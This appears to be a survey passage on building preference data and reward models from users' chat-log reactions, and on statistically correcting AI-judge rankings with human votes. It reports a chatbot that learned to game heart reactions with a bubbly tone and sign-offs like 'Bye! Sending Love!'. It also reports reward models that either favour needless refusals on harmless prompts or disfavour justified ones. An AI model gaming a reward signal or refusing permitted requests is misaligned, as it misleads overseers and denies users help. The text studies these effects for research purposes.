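A complaint in a chat log marks one answer as bad, but preference training usually needs two answers to the same prompt. Researchers therefore tend to treat the answer that drew the complaint as the rejected answer and have an AI model write a better one. Training on such pairs has raised scores on standard benchmarks. It is less certain how much of the improvement comes from the users' feedback, because AI models find the complaints, write the new answers and usually grade the results.

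### Turning complaints into preference pairs

*WildFeedback* is an early dataset of this kind. Researchers at Microsoft and several universities released it in 2024 and published the paper in 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. They started with the 148,715 WildChat conversations that had more than one turn. GPT-4 labelled the users' messages using an adapted version of SPUR's rules, which marked satisfaction in 5,447 conversations and dissatisfaction in 13,582. The paper reports that about 12.8% of conversations had either signal, but this figure adds the two groups together, so it counts conversations with both signals twice.

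On the 50 conversations that people also labelled, GPT-4 agreed with their final labels with a kappa of 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, close to the people's agreement with one another (0.70 and 0.54). GPT-4 missed many dissatisfied messages, but these misses mostly make the dataset smaller. Its false alarms were rarer but do more harm, because each one can cause an acceptable answer to be marked as rejected.

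To make a pair from the tenant's complaint about the long letter, GPT-4 first summarises what the complaint reveals, which is that the user prefers a short letter. The conversation up to the long letter becomes the prompt, and the long letter becomes the rejected answer. GPT-4 then writes a new letter as the preferred answer, given the summary as a hidden instruction and a reminder that the response should be safe. This method produced 20,281 pairs.

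In a second version of the dataset, the small model that the researchers wanted to train wrote both answers, one with the summary and one without. The user saw neither, so the label depends entirely on the assumption that the model followed the summary, which it often didn't. The researchers had GPT-4 compare the two answers in 500 pairs, using the user's preferences as a checklist. GPT-4 chose the intended answer in over 70% of the pairs it had written itself, but in only about 50% of those from smaller models. The researchers therefore discarded the small models' pairs that failed this check, leaving between 9,194 and 11,509 pairs for each model.

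Without the checklist, GPT-4 often chose the answer that ignored the user's wishes. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much the same when it judged repairs without being given the complaint.

### How much the users' reactions added

The researchers trained three small open models, Phi 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2, first to imitate the preferred answers and then with DPO. For comparison, they trained the same models on prompts from UltraFeedback, a popular dataset that contains no user reactions. GPT-4 alone picked the best of several answers to each of these prompts. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard.

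| Model | Who wrote the answers | Before training | After WildFeedback | After UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | GPT-4 | 15.4% | 32.4% | 30.5% |
| Llama 3 | GPT-4 | 20.6% | 32.9% | 32.6% |
| Qwen 2 | GPT-4 | 24.9% | 27.9% | 27.6% |
| Phi 3 | the model itself | 15.4% | 30.1% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3 | the model itself | 20.6% | 22.1% | 20.2% |
| Qwen 2 | the model itself | 24.9% | 36.1% | 29.2% |

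WildFeedback raised the win rate by about 10 points on average, and UltraFeedback by about 8, so most of the gain was available without any users. On the other benchmarks, UltraFeedback did better in one of the six comparisons on MT-Bench and in three of the six on AlpacaEval 2.0's plain win rate, although the paper describes WildFeedback as consistently better.

The remaining 2 points might not come from the complaints either. WildFeedback's prompts are real conversations, several times as long as UltraFeedback's, and Arena-Hard's prompts also come from real users, so the prompts could explain the difference. When Liu and colleagues kept the prompts the same and changed only whether the answers used the complaint, they found no consistent benefit from using it.

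Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, used WildFeedback's labels in a simpler way. They kept the answer the user disliked as the rejected one and had the model being trained write the preferred answer, given the user's complaint and an instruction to improve. They then trained the model with DPO, had the improved model write new preferred answers, and repeated the process. They didn't use a stronger model to write the answers or a reward model to check them, but assumed that each new answer was better than the disliked one.

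After two rounds, the WildBench score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rose from 48.7 to 51.7, and that of a 14-billion-parameter version rose from 55.1 to 58.3. A rival method, SPIN, used answers that had satisfied users as the preferred ones and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. It lowered the smaller model's score to 37.9, probably because the satisfying answers came from older versions of ChatGPT and Qwen2.5 could often do better. An answer that pleased a user in 2023 may therefore not be a good example for a newer model to copy.

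Wang and colleagues attribute their gains to users' real dissatisfaction, which they consider a better signal than artificial examples of bad answers. Their comparisons give only weak support for this. When they applied the same method to UltraFeedback, where GPT-4's scores determined which answers were bad, the WildBench gains were about as large (2 points for the smaller model and 4 for the larger one). Hiding the complaint from the model while it wrote the preferred answers also made little difference. The method may work mainly because it teaches a newer model to avoid answering like older ones.

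### A reward model trained on reactions

Pairs are not the only option. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, trained a reward model on labels for single answers. They first had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. About 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. They then used a finer scale on a much larger part of the log, dropped the neutral messages, and gave each remaining answer a label from 1 to 4:

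- 1: the user rejected the answer
- 2: the user pointed out an error
- 3: the user built on the answer with interest
- 4: the user was clearly satisfied

This produced about 186,000 labelled answers. The labels have an order, but the steps between them may not be equal. An answer labelled 4 is better than one labelled 2, but not necessarily by twice as much as one labelled 3. Ordinal regression respects this by turning the scale into three yes-or-no questions, namely whether the label y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. For an answer labelled 3, the correct replies are yes, yes and no, so training adjusts the model to raise

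ln P(y > 1) + ln P(y > 2) + ln(1 − P(y > 3))

Once trained, the model scores a new answer by adding up the three probabilities:

score = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6, which is the expected label. A developer can score several answers to the same prompt and use the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a preference pair. The labels come from different users with different questions, but any effect that raises or lowers the scores of all answers to a prompt equally does not change their ranking.

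Some of these labels are less directly based on users' reactions than they appear. If the user's message was unclear, the instructions allowed gpt-oss-120b to judge the answer itself and mark a good one as 3 or a bad one as a rejection. Peng and colleagues also relabelled 12,310 neutral cases as positive because the user's message closely resembled a nearby message that did express approval. They checked 20 of these cases and agreed with 90% of them. The relabelling enlarged the positive group by 29%, which implies a total of about 55,000 positive labels. That is nearly a third of the dataset, compared with only one reaction in 18 in the first sample. Part of the difference comes from counting interested follow-up questions as positive, but some of it may reflect the AI labeller's opinion of the answers.

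### Benchmark results

Reward model benchmarks test whether a model scores the best answer above the others. The table compares the larger version of WildReward, built on Qwen3-8B, with INF-ORM, a conventional reward model with 70 billion parameters. The last column shows a reward model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which is also built on Qwen3-8B. Its training data was 26 million preference pairs from public datasets, which people and AI models had checked together.

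| Benchmark | WildReward 8B | INF-ORM 70B | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 | 93.7 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 92.1 | 91.9 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 80.0 | 85.7 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 54.0 | 70.1 |
| PPE, human votes | 62.5 | 64.2 | 70.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 | 75.1 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 | 73.4 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that WildReward is comparable or superior to conventional reward models. It beat all eight earlier models they compared it with on PPE's test of correctness and on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style. It trailed seven of the eight on RewardBench. They did not include Skywork-Reward-V2, which had come out the year before and scores higher on every measure, though only negligibly so on the hard part of RM-Bench.

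The PPE row for human votes matters most when labels are meant to replace missing votes, because it measures how often a reward model picks the answer an Arena voter preferred. WildReward did so 62.5% of the time, slightly less often than INF-ORM, even though WildReward learned from real users. This may be because users usually complain about a definite fault, while voters often have to choose between two acceptable answers.

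Votes are the best training data for predicting votes. The Skywork team trained a separate reward model on each of about 40 public datasets, and the one trained on 100,000 Arena votes had the highest PPE score for human votes, at 69.4%. Its training and test votes came from the same website, which gave it an advantage. But it averaged 61.7 over all seven benchmarks, compared with 69.4 for the best model, so a model that predicts votes well can still be poor at recognising correct or safe answers.

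The gap between WildReward's scores for two answers is a useful measure of confidence in its label. On the normal part of RM-Bench, the gap was above 0.2 in about half of the pairs, and WildReward was right in 87% of these. A developer could therefore keep its label when the gap is large and send the other pairs to a stronger judge or a person.

Drawing the training data from many users also seems to help. Peng and colleagues trained reward models on datasets of equal size, and the models whose data came from ten times as many users did better. Jin and colleagues also found that a chatbot did better when trained on conversations from 1,268 people than on a similar amount of data from 10.

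### What users' reactions teach about refusals

When a chatbot properly refuses a harmful request, the user often complains, and a reward model trained on the complaint will treat the refusal as a bad answer. So Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to look for negative labels on justified refusals, and corrected about 572 of them, or 0.3% of the dataset. To test the effect, they retrained the smaller version of WildReward without the corrected labels, without the added positive labels, and without both.

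| Training data | Harmful prompts: prefers the refusal | Harmless prompts: prefers the helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the corrected refusals | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Without the added positive labels | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Without either | 39.7% | 95.5% |

Without the corrected refusals, the reward model preferred the proper refusal to a harmful answer only 28.5% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Its score on harmless prompts rose from 72.0% to 97.0% because it had learned to give refusals low scores in general, not because it had become better at recognising helpful answers. A model that always preferred an answer to a refusal would score 0% on the harmful prompts and 100% on the harmless ones.

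The complete model has the opposite weakness. It scores an unnecessary refusal above a helpful answer on 28% of harmless prompts, so a chatbot trained on its scores might refuse many reasonable requests. Refusals tend to be short and similar, which may be why so few labels had such a large effect. The third row is harder to explain, since the added positive labels had nothing to do with refusals. It suggests that these two scores can change a lot for incidental reasons, so the exact figures may not hold in another training run.

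The users who complained probably did dislike being refused, so their labels accurately recorded what they wanted. The developer overruled them because it wanted the chatbot to refuse anyway. It would still have to make that decision even if it could read users' reactions more accurately.

Meta had the same problem with heart reactions, which users of its chatbot can attach to an answer. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which answers would receive a heart, and found that it sometimes gave valid refusals low scores. Filtering out harmful conversations with a small safety classifier barely helped, so they added a separate reward model for safety and balanced the two during training.

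### How training exaggerates a labeller's tastes

A model trained on AI labels also learns the labeller's preferences, and training can make them stronger. Suppose an AI judge prefers bold text 60% of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good. A reward model trained on its labels will score answers with bold text slightly higher. The developer then has a chatbot write eight equally good answers to a prompt, four with bold text and four without, and makes a preference pair from the highest-scoring answer (preferred) and the lowest-scoring (rejected). If nothing else affects the scores, the answer with bold text will be preferred in every such pair, compared with 60% of the time in the judge's labels.

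Labels from users can have the same effect. Han and colleagues trained two versions of Meta's chatbot to earn heart reactions, with a small weight on this goal in one and a larger weight in the other, and tested each on at least a million prompts from live users. Heart reactions rose by 9.7% with the small weight and 28% with the larger one, and the most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. With too much weight on hearts, the chatbot's scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and it began to end its answers with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Users tend to leave a heart when they close a friendly conversation, so the chatbot had learned to imitate those endings.

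In *DRIFT* too, much of the apparent improvement may have come from longer answers, which many AI judges favour. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the smaller model's win rate rose from 37.7% to 46.6%, and the larger one's from 36.7% to as much as 48.6%. The benchmark's estimate of the win rate if both answers were equally long rose by only 3 and 4 points, rather than 9 and 12.

### Circular evaluation

An evaluation is circular when the AI models that supplied the training labels, or closely related models, also judge whether the training worked. The measured gain then partly reflects how well the trained model has learned to produce responses that the labelling models rate highly.

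WildFeedback used GPT-4 to build both its training data and its test. The 540 test tasks come from conversations in which GPT-4 detected a user reaction. GPT-4 also summarised the users' preferences, wrote the preferred answers for one version of the training data, and judged the trained models against the same kind of summary. Llama 3 trained on that version won 45.5% of comparisons with Llama 3 trained on UltraFeedback and lost 38.8%. Its win rate rose to 50.8% when GPT-4 used the summaries as a checklist. This shows that the model had learned to match GPT-4's interpretation of what users wanted. If GPT-4 consistently misinterpreted the complaints in some way, answers that fit the misinterpretation would have scored well on the test.

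The comparison with UltraFeedback partly avoids this problem, because GPT-4 also wrote the UltraFeedback answers and any preference for its own style should help both models. In a check on 200 conversations, GPT-4 agreed with human judges 57% of the time, and the judges agreed with one another 63% of the time. GPT-4 was therefore not much worse than a second person, but even people found it hard to tell which answer a stranger would have preferred.

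WildReward's best result on user reactions has a similar weakness. Peng and colleagues tested reward models on 948 answers from conversations left out of WildReward's training data, and WildReward was much better than its rivals at separating the answers users liked from those they disliked. But the test labels came from the same process as WildReward's training labels, and the rival models had not been trained on labels from that process.

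Tests with fixed answers are one way to avoid this circularity. Peng and colleagues also used WildReward to train Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 prompts. During training, the model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the answers WildReward scored highest and lowest became a preference pair. They tested the trained model on four benchmarks that a program can mark and two that need an AI judge.

| Test | Scored by | Before | After |
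|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | fixed answers | 83.6 | 87.9 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | fixed answers | 49.6 | 51.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | fixed answers | 48.0 | 48.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | a program | 78.7 | 82.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | GPT-4o-mini | 33.1 | 41.3 |
| Arena-Hard | GPT-4o-mini | 55.7 | 63.5 |

The average gain was 2.7 points on the first four tests and 8.0 on the two with an AI judge. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the labeller, gpt-oss-120b, both come from OpenAI, so similar biases may have inflated the larger figure. However, preference training mostly changes style and helpfulness, which the first four tests hardly measure, so the gain there would probably be smaller even with an unbiased judge. The gains in school maths and following instructions are good evidence that the chatbot improved in ways that do not depend on an AI judge's ratings.

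Jin and colleagues also used tests with fixed answers. Simulated users pointed to the faulty step in each of 10,000 wrong maths solutions, without giving the correction, and the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on its own revisions. Its average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. Human annotators had located each error, so the simulated users were more reliable than many real ones would be.

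### Results that rest on people

Very few of these gains are based on people's opinions of the trained chatbots. In *WildFeedback*, people checked samples of the labels and of GPT-4's judgements, but only AI judges scored the trained models. AI judges also measured the gains that Wang and colleagues report.

In the study by Jin and colleagues, ten people each judged 50 turns without knowing which model had written which answer. The version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on rewrites that used the follow-up messages beat the same model without that training 72.6% of the time. The judges hadn't written the messages, so they had to imagine what the users would have wanted. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers had Llama rewrite the chatbot's side of every conversation. The users therefore never saw the rejected answers, and some of their complaints may describe faults that those answers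 didn't have.

A second version, which won 74.0% of the time, relied less on what users wrote about particular answers. An AI model summarised each user's preferences from past conversations, and a conventional reward model used the summary to pick the best and worst of 64 answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, this raised the length-adjusted win rate from 20.9% to 77.9%, but the same reward model without the summaries reached 77.0%. The summaries made more difference when an AI judge assessed how well the answers suited the individual user, with a win rate of 61.0% with them and 52.7% without. People in the human study liked the trained chatbot, but the study did not include the version without summaries, so it is unclear whether learning about individual users was the reason.

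The live test at Meta is the only one of these studies in which real users reacted to the trained chatbot during their own conversations. It uses no AI judges, but it is still circular, because the researchers measured success by the same heart reactions they had trained the chatbot to attract. Only about 0.1% of answers receive a heart, so a 28% increase is roughly three more hearts per 10,000 answers. People who used hearts more on their first day were somewhat more likely to still be using the chatbot a week later, but this does not show that training a chatbot to attract hearts would keep more users.

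### Combining human and AI labels

The Skywork team tested how much human labelling improves a dataset that AI models mostly label. Their 40 million pairs came from existing public datasets rather than chat logs, and AI models had already labelled many of them, sometimes wrongly.

In the first stage, people checked a small set of pairs, using search engines and other tools where needed. AI judges labelled more pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt. The team trained a reward model on the results, found the kinds of pairs it got wrong, and collected more labels for those kinds. They did this eight times, until they had about a million pairs. In the second stage, they used the best reward model so far and another trained only on human-checked pairs to accept or reject the labels on the remaining millions of pairs. AI judges decided some of the disputed cases.

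In an experiment on the first round, filtering with AI judges alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar human-labelled examples improved the score from their filtering by 0.9 points. The gap between filtering without human guidance and the full method grew over the eight rounds, with final scores of 74.2 and 79.0. The full method reached 83.0 when the team also reversed the labels it had found to be wrong.

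The team acknowledges that these scores are limited because most reward model benchmarks take their correct answers from automatic methods or AI models. The team therefore also compared the filtering decisions with fresh human judgements. People agreed with 86% of the labels that the method kept and 92% of those it reversed. When two older reward models made the same decisions together, people agreed with 71% and 60%. On a separate set of human judgements that the team collected, its best 8-billion-parameter model matched people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o.

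How much care annotators took also mattered. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. Adding notes on what a good answer to each prompt should contain increased the gain to 1.1 points, and letting annotators look up facts and run code increased it to 3.2. Visitors to an arena usually vote under conditions closest to the first, although they do know what they wanted when they wrote the prompt.

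## Correcting AI labels with a small sample of votes

The Skywork team used human labels to decide which AI labels to keep in a training set. A ranking requires less information because it depends on averages. A researcher who knows how far an AI judge's average is from the voters' average doesn't need to find out which verdicts were wrong.

Votes alone often leave a ranking very uncertain. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) notes that the leading model on Arena's maths leaderboard in October 2026 could plausibly have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th. AI labels can cover every battle cheaply, but treating them as votes gives false precision. In *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, Tan and Zrnic (2026) used 280,737 Arena battles that had both a human vote and a verdict from a reward model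 trained by Arena. They calculated 90% confidence intervals for 73 models' win rates from the reward model's verdicts, and only 19% of the intervals contained the model's win rate among voters.

### The prediction-powered estimate

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, uses a small set of votes to measure the judge's average error, then subtracts that error from the judge's result on a much larger set. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, adapted it to the comparison of AI models. For model A's win rate against model B, the estimate is

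(judge's win rate for A over all pairs) + (average of vote − verdict over the voted pairs)

A vote or verdict counts as 1 if it favours A, 0 if it favours B and ½ if it is a tie.

Suppose a judge has compared A and B on 100,000 prompts and picked A on 62% of them. Users voted on a random 1,000 of these comparisons and preferred A in 55%, while the judge picked A in 60% of the same 1,000. The judge therefore overstates A's win rate by 5 points, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 5 = 57%.

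The estimate is higher than A's 55% share of the votes because the judge picked A slightly less often on the voted pairs than on the whole set. The random sample probably contained a few too many prompts that suit B, and the estimate corrects for that.

With n votes and N pairs that have only a verdict, the variance of the estimate is

Var(verdict) / N + Var(vote − verdict) / n

With 100,000 pairs, the first term is about 1% of the total. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 1,000 votes, so a million more AI labels would hardly reduce it.

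The method assumes that the voted pairs are a random sample of all the pairs and that the votes are independent. The researcher must use the same judge and prompt throughout, and must not have tuned the judge on the votes used for the correction. The judge doesn't have to be accurate. If it favours long answers, for example, it does so on voted and unvoted pairs alike, so the correction removes the effect on the average.

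### How much a judge adds to the votes

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. Suppose the judge in the example matches 75% of the votes. The vote and the verdict then differ by 1 or −1 on a quarter of the pairs and by 0 on the rest, so the variance of the difference is 0.25 − 0.05², or 0.2475. The variance of the votes is 0.55 × 0.45, which is also 0.2475. The corrected estimate therefore has a margin of error of about 3.1 points either way, the same as an estimate from the 1,000 votes alone.

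The researcher can do better by giving the judge a weight, λ, between 0 and 1:

λ × (judge's win rate over all pairs) + (average of vote − λ × verdict over the voted pairs)

A weight of 1 gives the plain correction and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. When the unvoted set is very large, the best weight is the covariance of votes and verdicts divided by the variance of the verdicts. The n votes are then worth as much as

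n / (1 − ρ²)

votes without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between votes and verdicts. In the example, 75% agreement gives a weight of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.49. The estimate becomes 56%, and the 1,000 votes are worth about 1,320.

| Judge's agreement with the votes | Worth of 1,000 votes, plain correction | Best weight | Worth of 1,000 votes, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 620 | 0.19 | 1,040 |
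| 67% | 760 | 0.33 | 1,120 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 0.50 | 1,320 |
| 85% | 1,680 | 0.71 | 1,950 |

At the 60% to 67% agreement that recent arena tests found, the plain correction is worse than using the votes alone. Giving the AI labels the best weight improves on the votes alone by only 4% to 12%, so an AI judge can reduce the number of votes needed but can't replace most of them.

Boyeau and colleagues got somewhat larger gains on real data. They took 16,000 Arena votes on 20 models, kept a few hundred at a time as the labelled sample, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge all the pairs. The correction made each sample as informative as one with 20% to 25% more votes, and it narrowed the confidence intervals without making them less accurate. With other judges, the gain ranged from 20% to 35%.

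A high agreement rate does not guarantee such a gain. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, Xu and Sun (2026) estimated how often GPT-4-1106-Preview, a 2023 version of GPT-4, beat other models on Arena. Voters preferred it in 76% of 5,360 battles, and GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, agreed with 72% of the votes. But a judge that picked GPT-4-1106-Preview every time would have agreed with 76% without identifying any of the battles that model lost. The correlation between GPT-5.2's verdicts and the votes was only 0.18, so adding its verdicts to 1,000 votes is about as useful as adding 30 more votes. When one model wins most battles, the correlation is a much better guide to the gain than the agreement rate.

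Xu and Sun propose using the judge only where it is likely to be right. They train a simple classifier to predict, from the prompt and the two answers, whether the judge will agree with the voter, and set the judge's contribution to zero where the classifier predicts disagreement. The correction still works because they apply the same filter to voted and unvoted pairs. In their tests with 100 to 500 votes, filtering gave clearly smaller errors than the standard weighted method, which barely improved on using the votes alone. The classifier must be trained on votes, so a researcher with very few may not see the same benefit.

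### From win rates to a ranking

The same correction works for a Bradley–Terry ranking. The usual fit minimises a loss L, the average of −ln(probability of the recorded result). Boyeau and colleagues minimise this instead:

L(votes) − λ × L(verdicts on the voted pairs) + λ × L(verdicts on the other pairs)

Any bias in the judge appears in both of the last two terms with opposite signs, so it cancels on average. With only two models, this amounts to correcting the win rate and converting it to points. The judge's uncorrected win rate of 62% for A would put A 85 points ahead of B. The plain correction reduces that lead to 49 points, and the best weight at 75% agreement reduces it to 42.

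A live arena doesn't match models uniformly. It may show new models or closely matched ones more often, and use earlier votes to decide which pairs come next. If preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, the pairs that meet most often have more influence on the estimated strengths, so the ranking depends partly on which pairs the arena shows most often. Sargent and colleagues correct for this by dividing each vote's contribution by the probability that the site would choose that pair. A vote on a pair with a 2% chance of appearing therefore counts five times as much as a vote on a pair with a 10% chance.

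The test used 10 models' answers to real prompts, with 10,000 votes and 30,000 further prompts that only the AI judges assessed. The simulated site usually chose among the five leading models. Without the weights, the standard prediction-powered method produced 90% intervals that almost never contained the true gap for at least one pair of models. With the weights, the intervals contained each true gap at least 88% of the time. Adding the AI judgements to the weighted votes cut the average squared error by 36%, which is like having 56% more votes.

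That gain would probably be smaller in a real arena. A Skywork reward model stood in for the users, and it always gives the same verdict on the same pair of answers. Its votes should be easier for AI judges to predict than those of thousands of visitors who often disagree with one another.

Frauen and colleagues avoid the Bradley–Terry formula. They can rank chatbots by a simpler score, such as the average chance of beating each of the others, which still has a clear meaning when preferences form cycles. A machine-learning model first predicts the human verdict for every prompt and pair of chatbots, with the AI judge's prediction as one of its inputs. If the judge is poor, the model can learn to ignore that input. They then use the votes to correct the average of these predictions, as in the prediction-powered estimate. To prevent overfitting from biasing the correction, they split the data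 into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others.

In simulations by Frauen and colleagues with 1,000 to 3,000 examples, 95% intervals from the uncorrected predictions contained the true scores 5% to 20% of the time, compared with 85% to 97% after the correction. Adding simulated judges reduced the error further, and more accurate judges reduced it more. Frauen and colleagues also ranked 20 models from the votes on 32,980 Arena prompts, and the result was similar to Arena's own early ranking. They tested how much an AI judge helps only in the simulations.

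### Correcting individual verdicts

A prediction-powered estimate fixes an average but leaves every label as it was. That is no help to a developer who wants to train a chatbot on those labels. Maia Polo and colleagues try to correct the verdicts themselves. Their method, Bridge, assumes that people and the judge respond to the same underlying preference, but that the judge also reacts to features such as length or bold text:

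judge's score = β × human preference + γ × features

The human preference is hidden, but a small set of votes is enough to estimate β, and a larger set is enough to estimate γ. The researcher can then reverse the formula to turn the judge's score for a new pair into probabilities that a person would choose A, choose B or call a tie.

They tried this without the features, using six judges on 5,000 single-question Arena battles and 20 to 320 votes for the adjustment. The adjusted probabilities were closer to the votes than the raw ones. On the Arena data, an ordinary logistic regression did about as well, so most of the benefit there came from having some votes to adjust to.

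With the features included, all six judges gave less credit than voters did for length and creativity, and more for bold text. The result for length can be consistent with the experiments in which several judges rewarded padding, since judges may favor longer answers but less strongly than Arena's voters do. These are associations in existing votes, so something else about long answers could also explain the difference.

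Bridge corrects individual labels, but the adjusted labels can still be biased if its assumed formula is wrong. The prediction-powered estimate stays unbiased however wrong the judge is. A researcher could use both methods, adjusting the labels with one set of votes and correcting the average of the adjusted labels with another.

### Rankings that allow for differing judges

When several AI judges assess the same models, their disagreements are also informative. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) gives each judge a reliability, so that noisy judges count for less. This helps only if the judges follow the same ranking with different amounts of noise. The framework can't represent a judge that prefers a different ranking, such as a coding expert among generalists.

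Yu and colleagues add a term for that. In their model, the log-odds that judge k prefers model i to model j are

γ_k × (μ_i − μ_j) + (judge k's own leaning towards i over j)

The μ values are the strengths that the whole panel supports, and γ_k measures how strongly judge k follows them. To keep the judges' leanings from explaining all of the labels, the statistical model restricts them to a few shared patterns, such as a group of judges that all favour a certain kind of chatbot.

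On a Chatbot Arena dataset, this method predicted 65% of held-out verdicts, compared with 58% both for pooling the judges and for adjusting only their reliability. On the most closely matched models, it predicted 68%, compared with 57% and 58% for the other two methods. It also showed that one judge, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the consensus very strongly but had unusually large leanings of its own. A method that measured only reliability might have given that judge too much weight.

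The method estimates the panel's consensus and gives votes no special status, so it cannot detect a taste that all the judges share, such as one for markdown. Yu and colleagues also tested it by adding a biased source with about as many comparisons as all the real judges combined. On the Arena data, the resulting ranking had a correlation of only 0.17 with the original, compared with 0.03 for pooling. Judge-aware ranking is useful for finding unusual judges, but a researcher who wants to know what users prefer still needs some user votes.

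### A new model without votes

Those users may have voted on other models. When a model comes out, nobody has voted on it yet, but the arena has votes and AI verdicts for many earlier models. Tan and Zrnic use these to estimate how wrong the AI verdicts are likely to be.

For each earlier model, the method subtracts the reward model's estimate of its win rate from its win rate among voters. It then adds the usual range of these gaps to the reward model's estimate for the new model. For example, if 90% of past gaps lay between −7 and +1 points, an estimate of 62% would become a range of 55% to 63%. The full method widens this range somewhat because the past gaps are also estimates.

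Tan and Zrnic tested this by treating each of the 73 models in turn as the new one. The corrected intervals contained the human win rate every time, and half of them were at most 6.7 points wide. That is about the precision that 1,000 votes gave in the earlier example, but the correction used no votes on the new model.

The method assumes that the AI verdicts misjudge the new model in a similar way to the old ones, which Tan and Zrnic call "task exchangeability". If a developer trained the new chatbot to score well with that reward model, the assumption would probably fail, because the chatbot's gap could be larger than any past model's. As votes on the new model arrive, the researcher can calculate a second interval from them and keep only the range where the two intervals overlap. Both intervals must then use a higher confidence level to allow for the extra chance of error.

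### When voters differ from non-voters

Every correction based on votes assumes that the judge's errors on the voted pairs are typical of its errors on the other pairs. The worked example used a random sample, but on most sites people choose whether to vote.

Suppose the 1,000 votes came from volunteers instead. The judge still overstates A's win rate by 5 points on their pairs, but it overstates it by 15 points on the other 99,000, perhaps because those users had little preference and split almost evenly while the judge still chose A more often. A's true win rate is then about 47%, but the corrected estimate is still 57%, which ranks the wrong model first.

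If the log records what makes voters different, weighting can solve the problem. Suppose half the conversations are short and half are long, and users vote on 40% of the short ones but only 10% of the long ones. The judge overstates A's win rate by 2 points on short conversations and by 12 on long ones, so its average error is 7 points. Four-fifths of the votes come from short conversations, so the plain correction subtracts only 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4 points.

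The remedy is to divide each vote's contribution by the chance that such a conversation gets a vote. A vote on a short conversation then gets a weight of 1/0.4, or 2.5, and one on a long conversation gets a weight of 10. Short and long conversations now count equally, and the correction is the full 7 points. However, the estimate is less precise, because the 200 votes on long conversations, out of 1,000, carry half the total weight. The whole set is only about as informative as 640 equally weighted votes.

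Frauen and colleagues use this weighting and state the two conditions it needs. The first, called "missing at random", is that among conversations that look the same in the log, whether the user votes is unrelated to which response they prefer. The second, "overlap", is that every kind of conversation has some chance of a vote. If that chance is very small, a few votes get very large weights and the estimate becomes unstable. In Arena's Direct Mode and in WildChat the chance is zero, so there are no votes to weight.

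The first condition is the bigger problem because it cannot be checked from the data. It fails if people vote mainly when they have a strong preference. Frauen and colleagues acknowledge that their correction cannot remove the resulting bias and suggest reporting a range of possible rankings instead.

### Asking a random sample for votes

A service can avoid the problem by choosing whose vote to ask for. It might select one battle in every hundred at random, before the user has seen either answer, and ask for a vote on it. The chance of selection is then known and does not depend on the user's opinion.

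The sample can be fairly small. To estimate A's win rate to within 2 percentage points, a researcher would need about 2,380 random votes without AI labels, 1,800 with a judge that matches 75% of the votes, or 1,220 with one that matches 85%.

A high response rate matters more than a large number of votes. If 900 of 1,000 selected users vote and 55% of them prefer A, the share among all 1,000 must be between 49.5% and 59.5%, whatever the other 100 think. If only 400 vote and split the same way, the share could be anywhere from 22% to 82%, and the sample is hardly better than one of volunteers. Money and effort are therefore better spent on getting replies from a small sample, for instance by paying users or holding back the next answer until they vote, than on collecting many more votes from people who would have voted anyway.

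The service can also ask for votes more often on comparisons where they are most useful, as long as it records the probabilities and keeps all of them above zero. Frauen and colleagues derive a rule that gives a higher chance to comparisons on which people are likely to disagree and which affect the ranking most, and a lower chance to those that are expensive to label. In their simulations, the rule reduced the average error by 4% to 15% compared with simple random selection. These differences were within the margin of error, so simple random selection loses little accuracy.

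With a better judge, the service can ask for votes on some pairs of models less often, but it can't stop asking. Sargent and colleagues prove that if the chance of asking for a vote on a pair shrinks towards zero, the estimate of how often one model beats the other can't improve at the normal rate as data accumulate, whatever judge the service uses. This is because people's votes vary even on the same prompt, and no judge can predict that variation. In their simulation of a site that tried to avoid showing expensive models, a judge that gave the true probability of each vote cut costs by 53% without loss of precision. A middling judge saved 14%, and a useless one saved almost nothing.

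The users of an existing log are no longer available to vote. A researcher can still draw a random sample of the stored prompts, generate a second answer to each, and pay other people to compare the two answers. Those votes satisfy the statistical assumptions, but they correct the AI judge towards the preferences of the paid readers, who have no more information about the user's situation than the judge has.
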